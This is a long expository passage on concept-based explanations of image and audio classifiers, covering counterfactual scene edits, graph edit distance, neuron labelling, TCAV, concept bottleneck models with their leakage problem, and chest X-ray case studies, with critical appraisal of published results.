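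The count can also include broader terms. "Device" then gets 2/3, because replacing the pacemaker with a drain leaves the number of devices unchanged. The higher figure for "drain" suggests that drains matter more than devices in general, but the only devices in this set's flagged X-rays are drains.

An importance of zero can mean either that no counterfactual involved the concept or that the counterfactuals added it as often as they removed it. Importance also depends on the choice of group, because images already in the desired class need no edits but still count in the denominator. Over all six X-rays, for example, the importance of "drain" would fall to 1/2.

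### Cats in bedrooms

Filandrianos and colleagues first tested the method on CLEVR-Hans3, the rendered solids with planted faults. They took test images that the classifier had assigned to class 2 and looked for edits that led to class 1, whose large cube was always grey in training. The most important additions were "grey", "large grey cube" and "large grey". For class 3, which has no planted fault, the additions were mainly "blue", "yellow" and "sphere", in line with its true definition. The individual counterfactuals were less helpful, and the researchers concede that they were not very intuitive.

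They then used photographs from COCO to explain a scene classifier trained on Places. Adding a child was the only edit needed to make the description of one bedroom photograph match that of another bedroom, which the classifier had called a playhouse. In a second pair of bedroom photographs, the only edit needed was adding a cat, and the classifier had called the bedroom with the cat a "veterinarian's office".

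Across all the photographs classified as bedrooms, the edits leading to "veterinarian's office" mostly added animals, especially cats and dogs. Together with the matching result on Visual Genome, this is good evidence that the classifier tends to call a bedroom with a pet a veterinarian's office. It is still only an association, since the edits change the descriptions and not the photographs. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues have since used an image-editing model to make suggested edits to the image itself (*V-CECE*, 2025).

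Missing edits can also be informative, but they are easier to misread. When changing the classification from bedroom to veterinarian's office, the program hardly ever removed a bed. Filandrianos and colleagues took this to mean that the classifier associates veterinarians' offices with beds. However, they had selected the photographs by searching COCO for particular combinations of objects, and every combination included a bed or a dining table. Any photograph that the classifier labeled a veterinarian's office therefore had to contain one or the other.

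Their result for "computer room" has a similar weakness. The edits often added people but never computers, and most photographs in that class showed people working in what looked like laboratories. The researchers concluded that people mattered more to the classifier than laptops did. That may be true, but an image set built around beds and dining tables probably contained few ordinary computer rooms. Testing this would require photographs of computer rooms with nobody in them.

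### Three levels of description

A set of concepts doesn't record relations, so "person, bicycle" describes both a cyclist and someone standing beside a parked bicycle. Dervakos and colleagues solved this in 2023 by attaching each relation to the object it starts from. The image becomes a set of sets, one for each object. The cyclist is {person, riding.bicycle}, while the bystander is only {person}. To compare two images, the program first computes the cost of turning each object in one into each object in the other, then uses these costs to match the objects. Both stages are minimum-cost matching, so the method stays fast.

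Folding loses the identity of the thing at the other end of the relation. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, describe a photograph of someone sitting on a motorbike in a shop, with another motorbike on the street outside. The person is probably a customer. Compare it with an invented second photograph, in which the person is on the motorbike in the street and the other one is in the shop:

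| Level of description | Customer in the shop | Rider in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Set of concepts | person, motorbike, shop, road | The same |
| Set of sets | {person, riding.motorbike}, {motorbike, in.shop}, {motorbike, on.road}, {shop}, {road} | The same |
| Whole graph | Person riding motorbike 1, motorbike 1 in shop, motorbike 2 on road | Person riding motorbike 1, motorbike 1 on road, motorbike 2 in shop |

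Only the graph distinguishes the two. Sets also ignore repetition, so a photograph of one cyclist can have the same description as a photograph of dozens.

For a coded X-ray report, the middle level may be enough. Most findings have their own location, severity and certainty, and an inner set can keep these with the finding they describe. "Pneumothorax, located in the left lung" and "effusion, located in the right lung" stay separate without a full graph. The graph is needed when two entries refer to the same thing, for example when a drain's tip lies inside one particular collection of fluid.

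### Why graphs are hard to compare

The edit distance between two graphs is the lowest total cost of changing both the nodes and the edges. Once edges count, the cost of pairing two nodes depends on the other pairs. Pairing motorbike 1 in one photograph with motorbike 1 in the other is a good choice only if the person, the shop and the road are also paired so that the edges match, so the quick algorithms for sets don't work here. Two photographs with 23 objects each, the average in the desert set, have about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ complete pairings.

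Calculating the edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is deciding whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. If the network has $n$ towns and $m$ roads, it can be compared with a ring of $n$ nodes, with each edge edit adding 1 to the distance. The distance is at least $m-n$, because the ring has that many fewer edges than the network. It is exactly $m-n$ when, and only when, the ring fits inside the network, meaning that the round trip exists. A method that always calculated the edit distance quickly would therefore also quickly determine whether there is a round trip.

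Small graphs are still manageable, but finding a counterfactual means comparing an image with every candidate. Dimitriou and colleagues reduce the work with a graph neural network, a network that turns a whole graph into one list of numbers:

1. Calculate the edit distance for about half of the pairs of graphs. For 500 photographs, they used 70,000 of roughly 125,000 pairs.
2. Represent the label of each node by a list of numbers in which words with similar meanings have similar values.
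3. Combine each node's list with those of its neighbours, and average the results over the graph.
4. Train the network until the squared distance between the lists for two graphs is close to their edit distance.
5. For a new question, choose the graph from another class whose list is most similar, and work out the actual edits for that pair alone.

If $u_i$ is the list for node $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, their formula for step 3 is

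$$h_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(u_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} u_j\Big)$$

They used a single layer, so the network applies this step only once. The sum can then be rearranged so that each node counts once for itself and once for each neighbour:

$$h_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1+k_j)\,u_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of neighbours of node $j$. In this form, the result depends on how many relations each thing has, but not on which things they connect. The customer in the shop and the rider in the street would get identical lists. The formula also omits the names of the relations, so "riding" and "beside" count the same. The trained network can recover some information about connections if it applies a non-linear step before averaging, as such networks usually do. Even so, relations have less influence on which image the program chooses than on the list of edits it then displays.

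### How well the approximation works

Dimitriou and colleagues compared their network with the 2023 method on 422 bird images from CUB and two sets of 500 Visual Genome photographs, one chosen for its many relations and the other drawn at random. In these tests, the 2023 method used sets of concepts without folded relations, so the results compare the simplest level of description with the most detailed one.

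| | Birds | Photographs with many relations | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes and edges per graph | 28.5 and 27.5 | 7.3 and 9.0 | 14.6 and 8.8 |
| Nearest image found, using sets | 2% | 25% | 20% |
| Nearest image found, using the network | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Average edits, using sets | 11.7 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Average edits, using the network | 10.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 |
| Time to calculate all edit distances | 12.8 hours | 3.9 hours | 5.2 hours |
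| Time to train the network | 9.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.5 hours |

The network was clearly better for birds. Each bird has many parts, and each part has its own colour and shape, so it matters which attribute belongs to which part. The average edit distance to the chosen image was 212 with the network and 264 with sets. Sets sometimes led to an image with an extra bird, or with only part of a bird in view.

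For everyday photographs, the two methods chose the same image about three quarters of the time, even in the set with many relations. When they disagreed, the network's choice was only 3 to 5% closer by edit distance. A plain list of objects seems nearly as good as this network for finding similar photographs of this kind.

Neither method found the nearest image often. The network's first choice matched the reference image in at most a quarter of cases, and its first four choices included it in 42 to 49%. Missing the nearest image matters little if the chosen one is almost as close. The reference was also imperfect, because Dimitriou and colleagues calculated the edit distances with a faster approximate method.

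The number of edits is a bigger problem when explaining a single decision. A random photograph had about 15 objects and 9 relations, and its counterfactual needed nearly 20 edits, which is close to describing a different photograph. Most of those edits must be incidental differences between the two scenes, and a reader can't tell which ones affected the classifier. Counting edits over many images helps, because incidental differences tend to vary while those the classifier depends on recur. A larger explanation dataset would also help, since it would contain closer matches.

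Other methods give shorter explanations by not requiring a complete match. Dimitriou and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that exchanges regions between images and needs access to the classifier's internals. According to the earlier method, a striped wing was enough to turn a grey catbird into a mockingbird. But the edited bird would have an eye ring and a grey breast, and no mockingbird in the dataset has both. The complete list of edits avoids such combinations because it always leads to a real image, but it includes differences that may not matter.

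The time savings were also modest because the network needs many calculated distances to learn from. Training took 29% less time than calculating every distance for the birds, and about 14% less for the photographs. Once trained, the network finds a counterfactual in a fraction of a second. But the researchers trained it on the same graphs that it searches, so a frequently changing collection would lose much of this advantage. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of graph-learning method for the same task.

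*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, puts all three levels in one system and lets the user choose according to the data and the available computing power. Sets of concepts are the fastest, sets of sets add simple relations, and graphs keep the whole structure. The graph level now has two options. One, meant for precision, is a network trained on calculated edit distances, as before. The other is a graph autoencoder, which learns to compress each graph into a short list of numbers and rebuild the graph from it. The autoencoder needs no edit distances for training and can process graphs it has not seen, so it suits larger or growing collections.

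It makes sense to start with sets and move to a more detailed level only if the classes seem to depend on the extra detail. If the edits add and remove the same few objects with no pattern, the classes may differ in the relations between objects.

### Drivers and pedestrians

For a dataset in which relations between objects had to matter, Dervakos and colleagues collected 259 images of people with bicycles or motorcycles from web search engines. Someone was riding in 190 of them, and the vehicle was parked in the other 69. The researchers sorted the images into "driver" and "pedestrian" by hand, so the "classifier" was a person whose criterion they already knew.

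Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole graphs and a newer scene-graph generator. They used three ways to count the edits that turned pedestrians into drivers. Counting objects alone gave little insight. The edits often added wheels, for instance, but both classes contain vehicles with wheels. Counting relations alone was better, because "riding" was often added. Counting each relation together with the two things it connects gave the clearest results. These edits added "man on bike" and "helmet on head", and removed "seat on bike". The removal makes sense because a rider covers the seat.

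As a check, the researchers replaced the graph generator with one program that captions the image and another that turns the caption into a graph. The resulting graphs were smaller, averaging 3 nodes and 2 edges instead of 10 and 9, but the most frequent edits had similar meanings. This makes it less likely that the result was specific to one generator.

The experiment shows that counterfactuals can recover a criterion based on a relation, even from imperfect automatic descriptions. It does not show what a trained neural network would rely on. A network might well learn to detect helmets, and the same list of edits would also be consistent with that.

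### A cough classifier that had learned the patient's sex

The most consequential result came from audio rather than images. Dervakos and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts COVID-19 from a cough recording, which had won an international competition. Its training data came from *Coswara*, a collection of breathing, cough and speech recordings from 2,635 people. They built the explanation dataset from the recordings of a different project, smarty4covid, whose participants also reported their age, sex and symptoms.

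Zarkogianni, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *The smarty4covid dataset and knowledge base*, measured the chance that such a classifier scores a random positive patient higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was up to 0.764 on recordings from Coswara but below 0.5 on those from smarty4covid, so what the classifier had learned from Coswara did not help it recognise the disease in the smarty4covid recordings.

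The counterfactuals suggested a reason, because changing the patient's sex was the most important of the edits that turned a positive prediction into a negative one. For one woman with a positive prediction, the nearest participant with a negative prediction differed only in being a man. Dervakos and colleagues then found that 42% of the women in the training data were positive, compared with 27% of the men. A classifier that could distinguish women's coughs from men's could therefore improve its training score without detecting the disease.

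Published accounts disagree about whether COVID-19 was more common among the men or the women in Coswara. Zarkogianni and colleagues write that it was significantly more common among the men. If that were true of the recordings used for training, the imbalance could not explain the classifier's behaviour. But both of their worked examples change a woman into a man to make the prediction negative, which fits a higher rate among women. The rerun by Dimitriou and colleagues is also consistent with this, since changing "male" to "female" was among the most frequent edits that made a prediction positive.

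The two accounts may also describe different parts of the data. In the full Coswara collection, 27% of the people who were either positive or negative were positive. Dervakos and colleagues report that 42% of the women and 27% of the men were positive, which would make the overall share higher than 27% unless the group contained almost no women. Their percentages probably apply to a smaller or earlier selection.

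In the rerun, the most frequent edits for a positive prediction added sneezing and a runny nose, which is closer to what one would want from such a classifier. Changing a patient's age from the forties to the twenties was also fairly common, and Zarkogianni and colleagues found that infection rates in Coswara also differed between age groups. One could test whether the sex and age edits reflect differences in infection rates by retraining the classifier on data with equal rates for each sex and age group, then checking whether those edits become rarer.

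## Using the same vocabulary inside the model

The rules "drain" and "pleural finding and device" both match the classifier's decisions on the six invented X-rays, so its outputs on those X-rays can't show which is right. Someone with access to the network's internal values can check how its score depends on drains. Someone free to train a new model can make it predict named findings first and decide from those. Both methods still need images with descriptions.

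### Labelling single neurons

A neuron is a unit in a layer of the network. For each image it outputs a number, its activation. Concept induction searches for a description that fits the images with high activations but not those with low ones. Sarker and colleagues ran the same search on warehouse photographs in 2017, using scene labels instead of a neuron's activations.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene. They then tried to label the 64 neurons in a layer near the output:

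1. Run 1,370 annotated photographs through the network and note each neuron's highest activation.
2. For each neuron, take the photographs that reach at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those that reach at most 20% as negative ones.
3. Link the annotated objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia.
4. Search for the concept, or combination of concepts, that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
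5. Collect new photographs of that concept from Google Images and check whether they activate the neuron.

The score in step 4 is called coverage. If $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative examples, $Z_1$ the positive examples that fit the description, and $Z_2$ the negative ones that don't, it is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Z_1|+|Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

One neuron had a maximum activation of 10.90, so its positive examples were the photographs with activations above 8.72 and its negative examples were those below 2.18. The search returned the label "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Of 186 new photographs of crosswalks, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the photographs collected for other labels.

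Coverage alone is a poor guide to whether a label is accurate. It was above 0.96 for every active neuron, but only 20 labels passed the check in step 5, which required 80% of the new photographs to activate the neuron. The label "dishcloth and toaster" had a coverage of 0.999, but only 16.0% of the photographs found with those words activated its neuron, compared with 39.1% of other photographs. High coverage is easy to reach when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that fits no image would score 0.99.

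*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure on SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes. This time 32 of the 64 labels passed. For 29 of these, a statistical test on further photographs confirmed that the neuron responded more strongly to the concept in its label than to others.

The 80% threshold may be looser than it sounds, because any activation above zero seems to count. Throughout the results, the median activation for other photographs is zero exactly when fewer than half of them count as activating the neuron. For a neuron labelled "snowy mountain", 53% of the other photographs counted as activating it, although their median activation was only 0.23, compared with 5.99 for snowy mountains. The statistical test is better evidence because it compares the strength of the activations.

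Many of the labels also restate the classes. Seven of the 32 amount to "snowy mountain" and three include "skyscraper", both of which are among the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. These neurons reveal less about how the network recognises a scene than a neuron for part of the scene would, such as the crosswalks in a street.

Object names suit the last layers of a network. For earlier layers, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used measured properties such as edges and texture. They tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a property on new crop images and confirmed 27.4%. The rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. It had little relation to how strongly a network relied on the background. The lowest rate, 19.2%, was for cassava, where that reliance was strong. The number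 of neurons that someone can name therefore does not measure how much a network relies on a shortcut.

A related system for chest X-rays, *CXR-LanIC* (2025), starts from 1.5 million candidate patterns and keeps about 500 to 1,000. Each retained pattern has to be active in only some of the images, and a multimodal language model has to recognise it on new images with at least 80% agreement. A typical X-ray then has 10 to 30 active patterns, with names such as "pulmonary vascular congestion". The selection also favours patterns related to five diagnoses. This keeps the explanations tidy, but it could discard a pattern that responds to chest drains, which someone checking for a shortcut would want to see.

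### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

A network can spread a concept over many neurons, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) therefore represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The user collects images with the concept and random images without it, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with the concept.

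Let $f(x)$ be the activations for image $x$ and $h_k$ the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a small distance $\epsilon$ in the concept's direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

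To summarise a whole class, Kim and colleagues use the share of its images for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images labelled with class $k$, and TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

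The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that raises every image's score by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1. The choice of layer matters too. In a network like DenseNet-121, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged channels, so at that layer the gradient is just the list of weights $w_c$. The sensitivity is then

$$S_{C,c}(x) = w_c \cdot v_C$$

which doesn't depend on the image. Every image gets the same answer, and for a given vector the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Differences between images can appear only at an earlier layer.

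For the invented pneumothorax classifier, a user could compute one vector for drains and another for pacemakers. If the pneumothorax score rose with the drain vector but not with the pacemaker vector, that would favour the rule "drain" over "pleural finding and device", and the user would not need to find the rare X-ray that distinguishes the two rules. The examples used to compute the drain vector should all show a pneumothorax, some with a drain and some without, because otherwise the vector could represent the disease instead of the drain.

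Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture.

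The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use concept vectors to find and remove shortcuts, including pacemakers in chest X-rays. They start with a few images that show the suspected object and compute a vector $v$ for it. Each remaining image then gets the score

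$$s(x) = v \cdot f(x)$$

A person looks at the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and computes a better vector. This makes it much quicker to find every image with a pacemaker, and would also help find devices that radiology reports leave out. The vector can then be used to locate the object in each image and to help retrain the network to ignore it. Pahde and colleagues report that this reduced shortcuts in three types of network on four medical datasets. They also warn that the usual linear classifier can give a misleading direction, because it is fitted to whatever separates the two sets best.

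Small findings are harder. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) used vectors to change the appearance of chest X-rays. This worked well for an enlarged heart but less well for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that can be small. The vectors came from a separate network that compresses and rebuilds images, so they represent how a finding looks, which may not be what a diagnostic classifier uses. A review of tissue imaging, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), describes TCAV as still largely confined to research. One reason for caution is that TCAV assumes a straight boundary between images with and without the concept.

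### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, $g$, turns the image into a score for each named concept, and the second, $f$, turns those scores into a decision:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The second stage never receives the image. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concept scores that the trained first stage outputs. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a weight sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to the accuracy of the final decision.

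They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The typical error was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The ten findings are the ones radiologists use to determine the grade, so they contain most of what the second stage needs. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the other two bottleneck models about 24%.

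The same experiment shows a limit of concept vectors. When Koh and colleagues used a linear model to read the knee findings out of the ordinary network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck, which was trained to predict those findings. The ordinary network did not represent the findings in a form that a linear model could easily recover, so training a network to represent a concept is more reliable than looking for the concept afterwards.

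A doctor can also correct a bottleneck model. If the model scores a flaw in the image as a bone spur, the doctor can set that score to zero, and the second stage recalculates the grade. In simulations, Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of the concepts raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary network. An ordinary network has no concept scores to correct. A network that predicts concepts alongside its decision does have them, but changing them has no effect because the decision doesn't depend on them.

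Corrections only help when the first stage has misread a concept. Suppose a bottleneck model had learned to flag an X-ray whenever the score for "drain" is high. This rule would reproduce all six invented decisions, including the wrong ones for x3 and x4. X-ray x3 has a drain, and if we assume x4 has none, a doctor would find nothing wrong with either drain score. The fault lies in the second stage, where a developer could see the dependence on drains and remove it.

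### When concept scores carry extra information

A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information about more than the concept it is named for. Suppose a model scores an effusion at 0.9 if the X-ray also shows a drain and at 0.8 if it doesn't. Both scores mean "effusion present", so a test of concept accuracy finds no error. But the second stage can use the difference to infer whether there is a drain, even if the vocabulary has no concept for drains. This is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

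*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition. Let $I(A;B)$ be the amount of information that $A$ provides about $B$. The score $\hat{C}_i$ for concept $i$ leaks information about the class $Y$ if it provides more than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

A score can also leak information about other concepts. Some models connect the second stage directly to the image, which bypasses the concepts.

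Leakage makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor changes the effusion score from 0.8 to 1 to express certainty, the second stage may react as if someone had added a drain. Joint training encourages leakage most when the vocabulary omits something useful, because the model can improve its decisions by encoding the missing information in the scores.

Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so detecting it requires a separate test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concepts and one from the model's scores. If the scores work better, they must contain information beyond the true concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed a measure based on information theory, but tested it mostly on artificial data.

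One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard bottleneck. Rounding removes the differences between scores that carry hidden information, but also those that reflect real uncertainty, so a doubtful effusion counts the same as an obvious one. Training the two stages independently also helps, because a second stage trained only on true concepts can't learn a hidden code.

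### Two chest X-ray models built with a radiologist

Rafferty and colleagues built their 2025 model, XpertXAI, with the 17 concepts from one radiologist's phrase list. The first stage is an InceptionV3 network, a common image classifier. The second is a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to assign the X-ray to lung cancer, one of four other conditions, or healthy. They trained the stages independently. A typical tree trained on concepts that are either 0 or 1 tests only whether a score is above one half, so it should work much like a hard bottleneck.

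The explanation consists of the two concepts with the highest scores. Measured against the concepts in the radiologists' reports, these had a precision of 0.772 and a recall of 0.882, for an F1 score of 0.823. The F1 score was 0.703 for a bottleneck model that found its own concepts and 0.527 for CXR-LLaVA, a language model that writes reports. (The paper also gives a higher set of figures, with 0.842 for XpertXAI, but only the lower set agrees with the precision and recall.) One radiologist rated explanations for 60 X-rays and judged all those for healthy patients and most of those for cancer fully relevant.

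These explanations describe what the first stage detected, but they don't show which concepts the tree used. A tree can base its decision on the absence of a concept or on one that ranked third.

The 2026 model, XpertCausal, fixes this. Its concept list has 11 entries, and a radiologist marked each link between a condition and a concept as strong, weak or absent. The second stage reasons from conditions to the findings they cause. If $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from condition $j$ to concept $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the concept appears without any of the conditions, then

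$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

where $y$ records which conditions the patient has. This is called a noisy-OR, because any one of the conditions may produce the finding but none is certain to.

Take "absent lung markings", which has a strong link to pneumothorax, and suppose that $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.7$. The finding then appears in 5% of patients with none of the conditions and in $1-0.95\times0.3$, or 71.5%, of those with a pneumothorax. The model uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards. If 5% of patients have a pneumothorax and the others have no linked condition, the chance of a pneumothorax once the finding is present is

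$$\frac{0.715\times0.05}{0.715\times0.05+0.05\times0.95}\approx0.43$$

With so few conditions, the program can do this for every combination. The finding is 14.3 times as likely with a pneumothorax as without one (0.715 divided by 0.05). The logarithm of such a ratio measures how much the concept contributes to the diagnosis, and XpertCausal displays the concepts that contributed most.

Rafferty and colleagues compared it with three other models, one of which has the same structure but learns its links from the data. AUROC, the ranking measure reported earlier for the cough classifier, is averaged here over the diagnoses. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

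| Model | F1, 2025 study | F1, 2026 study | AUROC, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InceptionV3 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.683 |
| XpertXAI | 0.861 | 0.680 | 0.736 |
| XpertCausal's structure with learned links | Not tested | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| XpertCausal | Not tested | 0.711 | 0.797 |

Both bottleneck models beat the ordinary network, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. XpertXAI's lead in F1 was 0.23 in the first study and 0.07 in the second, which used different labels and concept lists. In one place, the 2025 paper gives the ordinary network's F1 as 0.74, which would halve XpertXAI's lead in that paper.

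The ordinary network may also have been a weak baseline. In the 2026 study, the first stage of the bottleneck models had the same architecture and reached an average AUROC of 0.801 on the 11 concepts, including 0.865 for an enlarged heart and 0.842 for pleural disease. Yet the ordinary network reached only 0.683 on closely related diagnoses from the same reports, which is odd. The bottleneck models were also trained on concept labels that the ordinary network never received. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on both concepts and diagnoses but without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues tested one. It made fewer errors than any bottleneck model on the bird task, but its errors on the knee task were slightly larger than those of the best bottleneck model.

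The learned links show why the radiologist's restrictions are useful. Without them, the model gave pneumothorax a link of 0.46 to the concept "unremarkable", which is supposed to indicate a healthy chest. This may be because a report can describe a pneumothorax and also call the heart unremarkable. In XpertCausal, the radiologist had ruled out this link.

XpertCausal's explanations also matched the reports best when they were short, though Rafferty and colleagues show this only in a chart, without giving the numbers. With five concepts, the version with learned links did slightly better. For one X-ray whose report mentioned a mass at the hilum, XpertCausal displayed "mass" and "irregular hilum or mediastinum", while XpertXAI displayed "mass" and "opacities". Neither study measured leakage, which is more of a concern for XpertCausal because its second stage uses the exact scores.

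### Asking a model for its own reasons

Multimodal language models can classify an image and explain the decision in the same answer, without further training. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each prompt contained one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, followed by a new image. The researchers asked for the class alone or for one of four kinds of explanation. The most formal kind was a set of description-logic statements, or axioms, like those in an explanation dataset.

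A fifth model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows two of its nine ratings. The averages without Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the four models, come from the published results for each model.

| Requested explanation | Accuracy, all four models | Accuracy without Qwen3 VL 8B | Names distinguishing features | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 93.3% | – | – |
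| Plain text | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1% | 92.8% | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| If-then rules | 92.3% | 92.2% | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Logical axioms | 90.1% | 92.5% | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining a decision makes it less accurate, but most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0% with axioms. The other three models lost less than one percentage point on average, which is within the margin of error. Axioms reduced the quality of the explanations more clearly. The models mostly kept to what was visible, but they often failed to say what set the class apart, and their logic was poor. If-then rules were the best compromise, since with them the models named distinguishing features more often than in plain text and lost only a little accuracy. The four models were small or have since been surpassed, so current ones may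 handle axioms better.

Answers that named distinguishing features were also more often correct, though the correlation was modest (0.30 to 0.35 for everything except axioms). A vague explanation could therefore be a weak sign that the decision is wrong. These results do not show that the stated features led to the decision, because the judge compared each explanation with the image and had no access to the model's workings.

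*X-Ray-CoT* (Ng, Sun and Tang, 2025) describes a system that detects findings in chest X-rays and has a language model reason from them to a diagnosis. Its balanced accuracy was 80.5%, against 80.0% for the best black-box model. The human evaluation of its reports was only preliminary. The language model also receives features taken directly from the image, so it can reach a diagnosis without using the listed findings, as in a bottleneck model with a bypass.

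### Build an interpretable model or examine an existing one

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for building interpretable models. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is interpretable. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

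The results on knee X-rays support the point about accuracy, but those on birds show that accuracy depends on the vocabulary. A bottleneck model also only partly satisfies Rudin's demand, because its second stage can be a short decision tree, but the network that detects the concepts is as opaque as any other.

The usual reply is that opaque models are already in use, and someone has to examine them. Two years before Rudin's paper, Kim and colleagues noted that replacing a model that works well can be costly. The argument about incomplete explanations is also weaker when the purpose is to find faults. The rule about grey cubes missed a quarter of the images in its class, but it still showed what the classifier had learned. Rudin's objection is stronger when a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether to trust the result for one patient, since that patient may be an exception.

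Rules and counterfactuals suit a hospital that has only the classifier's outputs, and anyone who doesn't yet know what fault to look for. The manufacturer can use concept vectors to check a specific suspicion, such as drains, with a few dozen well-chosen images. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 images per concept were enough. A bottleneck is worth building when a team already plans to train a new model, the reports already contain the concepts, and a doctor will be there to correct the predicted concepts. The vocabulary should also include devices, which the radiologist's phrase list left out.

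## Testing whether the explanation is true of the classifier

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier responds to. The search for rules and counterfactuals doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier receives only the pixels, not the descriptions. Suppose most patients with chest drains are too ill to leave their beds, so staff X-ray them with a portable machine. A classifier that has learned to recognise images from portable machines will then make decisions that fit a rule about drains.

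Liartis and colleagues concede this, but reply that the errors move into the data and the hierarchy, which are easier to control in most settings. That is true of a wrong code, but the most serious errors here are gaps, which are hard to notice. Even if all six invented X-rays were described accurately, the set would still lack the one with a pneumothorax and a pacemaker.

Spanos and colleagues, from the same Athens group, put the objection more bluntly. They write that earlier methods based on descriptions, including their own, assume that the classifier uses the same concepts as people but give no evidence for it.

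### Properties that occur together

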